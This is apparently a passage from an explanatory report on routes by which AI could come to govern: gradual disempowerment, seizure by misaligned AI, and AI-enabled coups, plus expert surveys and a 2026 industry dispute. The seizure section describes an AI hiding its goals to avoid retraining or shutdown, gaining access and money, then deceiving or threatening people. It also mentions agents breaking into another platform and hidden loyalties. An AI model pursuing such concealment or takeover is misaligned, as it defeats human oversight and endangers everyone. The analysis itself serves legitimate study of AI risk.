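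Public opinion protects against AI rule more in some countries than in others. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favored giving some of their national parliament's seats to an algorithm. Support was 66% in Spain, but 69% of people in Britain were opposed. The question was hypothetical, and many people may have used it to complain about politicians. Even so, the result suggests that voters who distrust politicians may welcome AI. Rama presented Diella as a cure for corruption. In the United States, opposing AI rule may help a candidate. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, who may run for president in 2028, said in November 2026 that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents."

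These protections make it unlikely that a democracy will soon vote openly to let AI govern. AI could still gain control if people gradually stopped overruling it, if it took power by itself, or if a few people used it to take power and then depended on it.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the slow route. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight in armies, and people can refuse. If AI does most of this work, governments will have less reason to listen to people, even if every election takes place on time.

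The process could go like this:

1. Companies and citizens use AI to write thousands of detailed applications, appeals and lawsuits, so public agencies need AI to answer them.
2. Agencies stop training the staff who could have done the work without it.
3. AI replaces workers in the wider economy, and the government gets more of its money from the owners of AI and less from wages. The US federal government now gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes.
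4. Those owners, or the AI systems that run their companies, gain more influence over laws. AI also produces more of the news and arguments that voters see.
5. Politicians who want to reverse the process find that they need AI to plan the reversal, and that their country would become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

Each of these steps could look sensible to the people who take it. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari expressing a similar fear, that in "five or 10 or 20 years" nobody may understand finance, politics or science any longer. People could then keep all their legal rights without being able to use them well.

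Ryan Greenblatt doubts that this could happen if developers learn to make each AI system do what its user wants, at little extra cost. AI would then make government easier to understand, since a voter could ask her own AI whether a law would harm her, and people could use their investment income to protect their interests. This objection is strong for people who own capital or have a reliable AI adviser, but weaker for everyone else. Even good advice may not help people who have nothing left to bargain with.

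Evidence from existing countries is mixed. Many oil-rich governments that don't need their citizens' taxes are undemocratic, as the theory predicts. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have great influence in most democracies because they vote. Strong institutions can therefore protect people whose work the state doesn't need. In these countries, however, soldiers, police and officials are human and can refuse orders.

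This route gives the latest dates because AI has to become capable of the work, then agencies have to adopt it and politicians have to stop overruling it. Suppose AI can do nearly all of a ministry's office work by 2032. If agencies take 15 years to depend on it and politicians take another 15 to lose the ability to overrule it, AI gains control in 2062. If each of these delays lasts five years instead, it gains control in 2042. Nobody has measured either delay, and people would probably notice the loss of control only when they tried to reverse a decision and failed.

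### Seizure by misaligned AI

An AI system with goals its developers did not intend might take power without waiting for anyone to adopt it. It would have some reason to hide those goals while people could still retrain it or switch it off. It could earn trust by doing useful work, gain access to computers and money, and act openly only once people could no longer stop it. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI systems gain influence over the US government and military in this way, then kill nearly everyone in 2030.

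Methods for giving AI the right goals are still imperfect. In his response to a 2026 survey of technology experts, *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (Stiennon, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Nisan Stiennon warns that developers probably won't fix these problems before AI becomes much more powerful. Still, an AI would need far more capability to defeat a government than to disobey occasionally. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform, but OpenAI was able to pause the work.

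In *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo disagreed with people who expect economic growth to give several years of warning. He thought the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster caused by AI, could come before AI had any visible effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces.

GDP measures production, but an AI could gain power without producing much. A company might use its best system for its own research and sell only weaker ones. The AI could become extremely good at hacking, persuasion or military strategy before any factory had reorganized to use it. In another essay from 2020, Kokotajlo used the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as precedents for small groups taking over much larger societies. World output in the 1520s would have given little warning of either conquest.

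If Kokotajlo is right, economists' forecasts of ordinary growth until 2050 are little help in predicting when AI might take control. A skeptic can reply that an AI would need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, and that people will run most of these for years, so an AI that disabled its human opponents too early might soon stop working. But it wouldn't need robots for everything if it could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the work, as human dictators do.

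A seizure of power by AI would probably happen within months or years of AI becoming capable of it, because it would not depend on slow adoption. AI could be in control around 2030 if it surpasses human experts before then, and could still seize power before 2050 if it surpasses them in 2045. A seizure might never happen if developers give AI the intended goals, or can reliably detect and stop systems that have other goals. A forecaster who considers only this route should therefore give a probability that it happens at all before giving a date.

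### Rule by a small group

Anyone who seizes power today needs help from many other people. In August 1991 a coup in the Soviet Union failed after elite troops refused to attack the Russian parliament. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection, because a leader could replace the people who might refuse. They describe three dangers:

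- **Loyalty to one leader.** A president or company head could deploy AI soldiers and officials that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalties.** A developer could train an AI to serve him and hide this from its other users. The AI might pass the same loyalty on to the systems it helps to build.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have sole use of an AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

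Exclusive access to powerful models may already be growing more likely. Castro reports that as internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI have become more capable, employees have asked whether some would ever be safe to release. Keeping a dangerous model private prevents the public from misusing it but gives its owners an advantage that nobody else can check.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend searching AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most powerful ones, and training military and government AI to refuse illegal orders. *Liberty by Design* argues that new laws alone could not restrain an executive branch run on superintelligence, and that AI would have to help with oversight. These remedies also move some power to AI. A robot that refuses to join a coup overrules a human commander, and someone has to decide in advance which orders it should treat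 as illegal.

A coup could happen as soon as AI can replace enough soldiers and officials, or help a small group defeat them. Physical robots may take longer to develop than software, but a group that already controlled a government could begin with hacking, surveillance and drones. A coup in the 2030s is therefore plausible if AI progress continues at its 2026 pace. The risk may be greatest when one company or government has a large lead in AI, because no one else could use equally good AI to resist.

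At first, however, the new rulers would still be in charge, and AI would run the world only if they could no longer overrule it. They would depend on it for information, security and defense against one another, and they would have removed the people who could have warned them that something was wrong. A dictator with a misaligned AI would probably lose control faster than an elected government with the same AI.

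### What experts expect about human control

*The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports the nearest thing to an expert poll on these questions. Between June and August 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists whether AI systems in 2035 would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. About 56% said no and 44% said yes.

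Those who said no often argued that companies and governments gain little by giving people more control, and that people choose convenience over control. Those who said yes expected regulation, better design and customer demand to protect people's control. Both groups expected AI to play a larger part in people's decisions.

The organizers chose whom to invite rather than drawing a random sample, so the 56% doesn't represent experts in general. It also isn't the probability that AI will be in charge by 2035. The question was about decisions in people's own lives, such as choosing a route or applying for a loan, and people can lose control of these to companies as well as to machines. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University made this last point in his answer, saying he expected people in 2035 to ask which humans are in control rather than whether humans are.

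Elon University asked experts new questions between December 2025 and February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that 386 of more than 4,000 invited experts replied, again a non-random sample. About 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and major social systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this in 20 to 30 years. Asked about the time when AI has this larger role, 56% thought it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions.

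The two 56% figures come from different questions, so the match is a coincidence. If the same people answered both of the 2026 questions, between 38% and 56% of them expected AI to have this much influence within ten years. The lower figure is the smallest possible overlap between 82% and 56%. But the wording covers both a map app that suggests a turn and a system that nobody can overrule, so the answers don't show how many experts expected AI to be in control.

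### The November 2026 dispute

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters compare this to driverless cars, arguing that once a machine is clearly safer, refusing to use it leads to more deaths.

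The article also included earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". That month he also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies used them first. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

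Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. According to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), he opposed letting AI govern but thought it was often desirable for AI to complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

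Two rival executives had already spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have "agency over the future" and, Castro reports, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with that criticism.

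All three leaders therefore oppose AI rule in public, which makes an openly planned handover less likely in the next few years. They also sell systems that take over longer and more important tasks, and AI systems that do enough of these tasks can end up governing. For example, a finance minister might ask an AI only to prepare a budget, but then have no basis for changing it.
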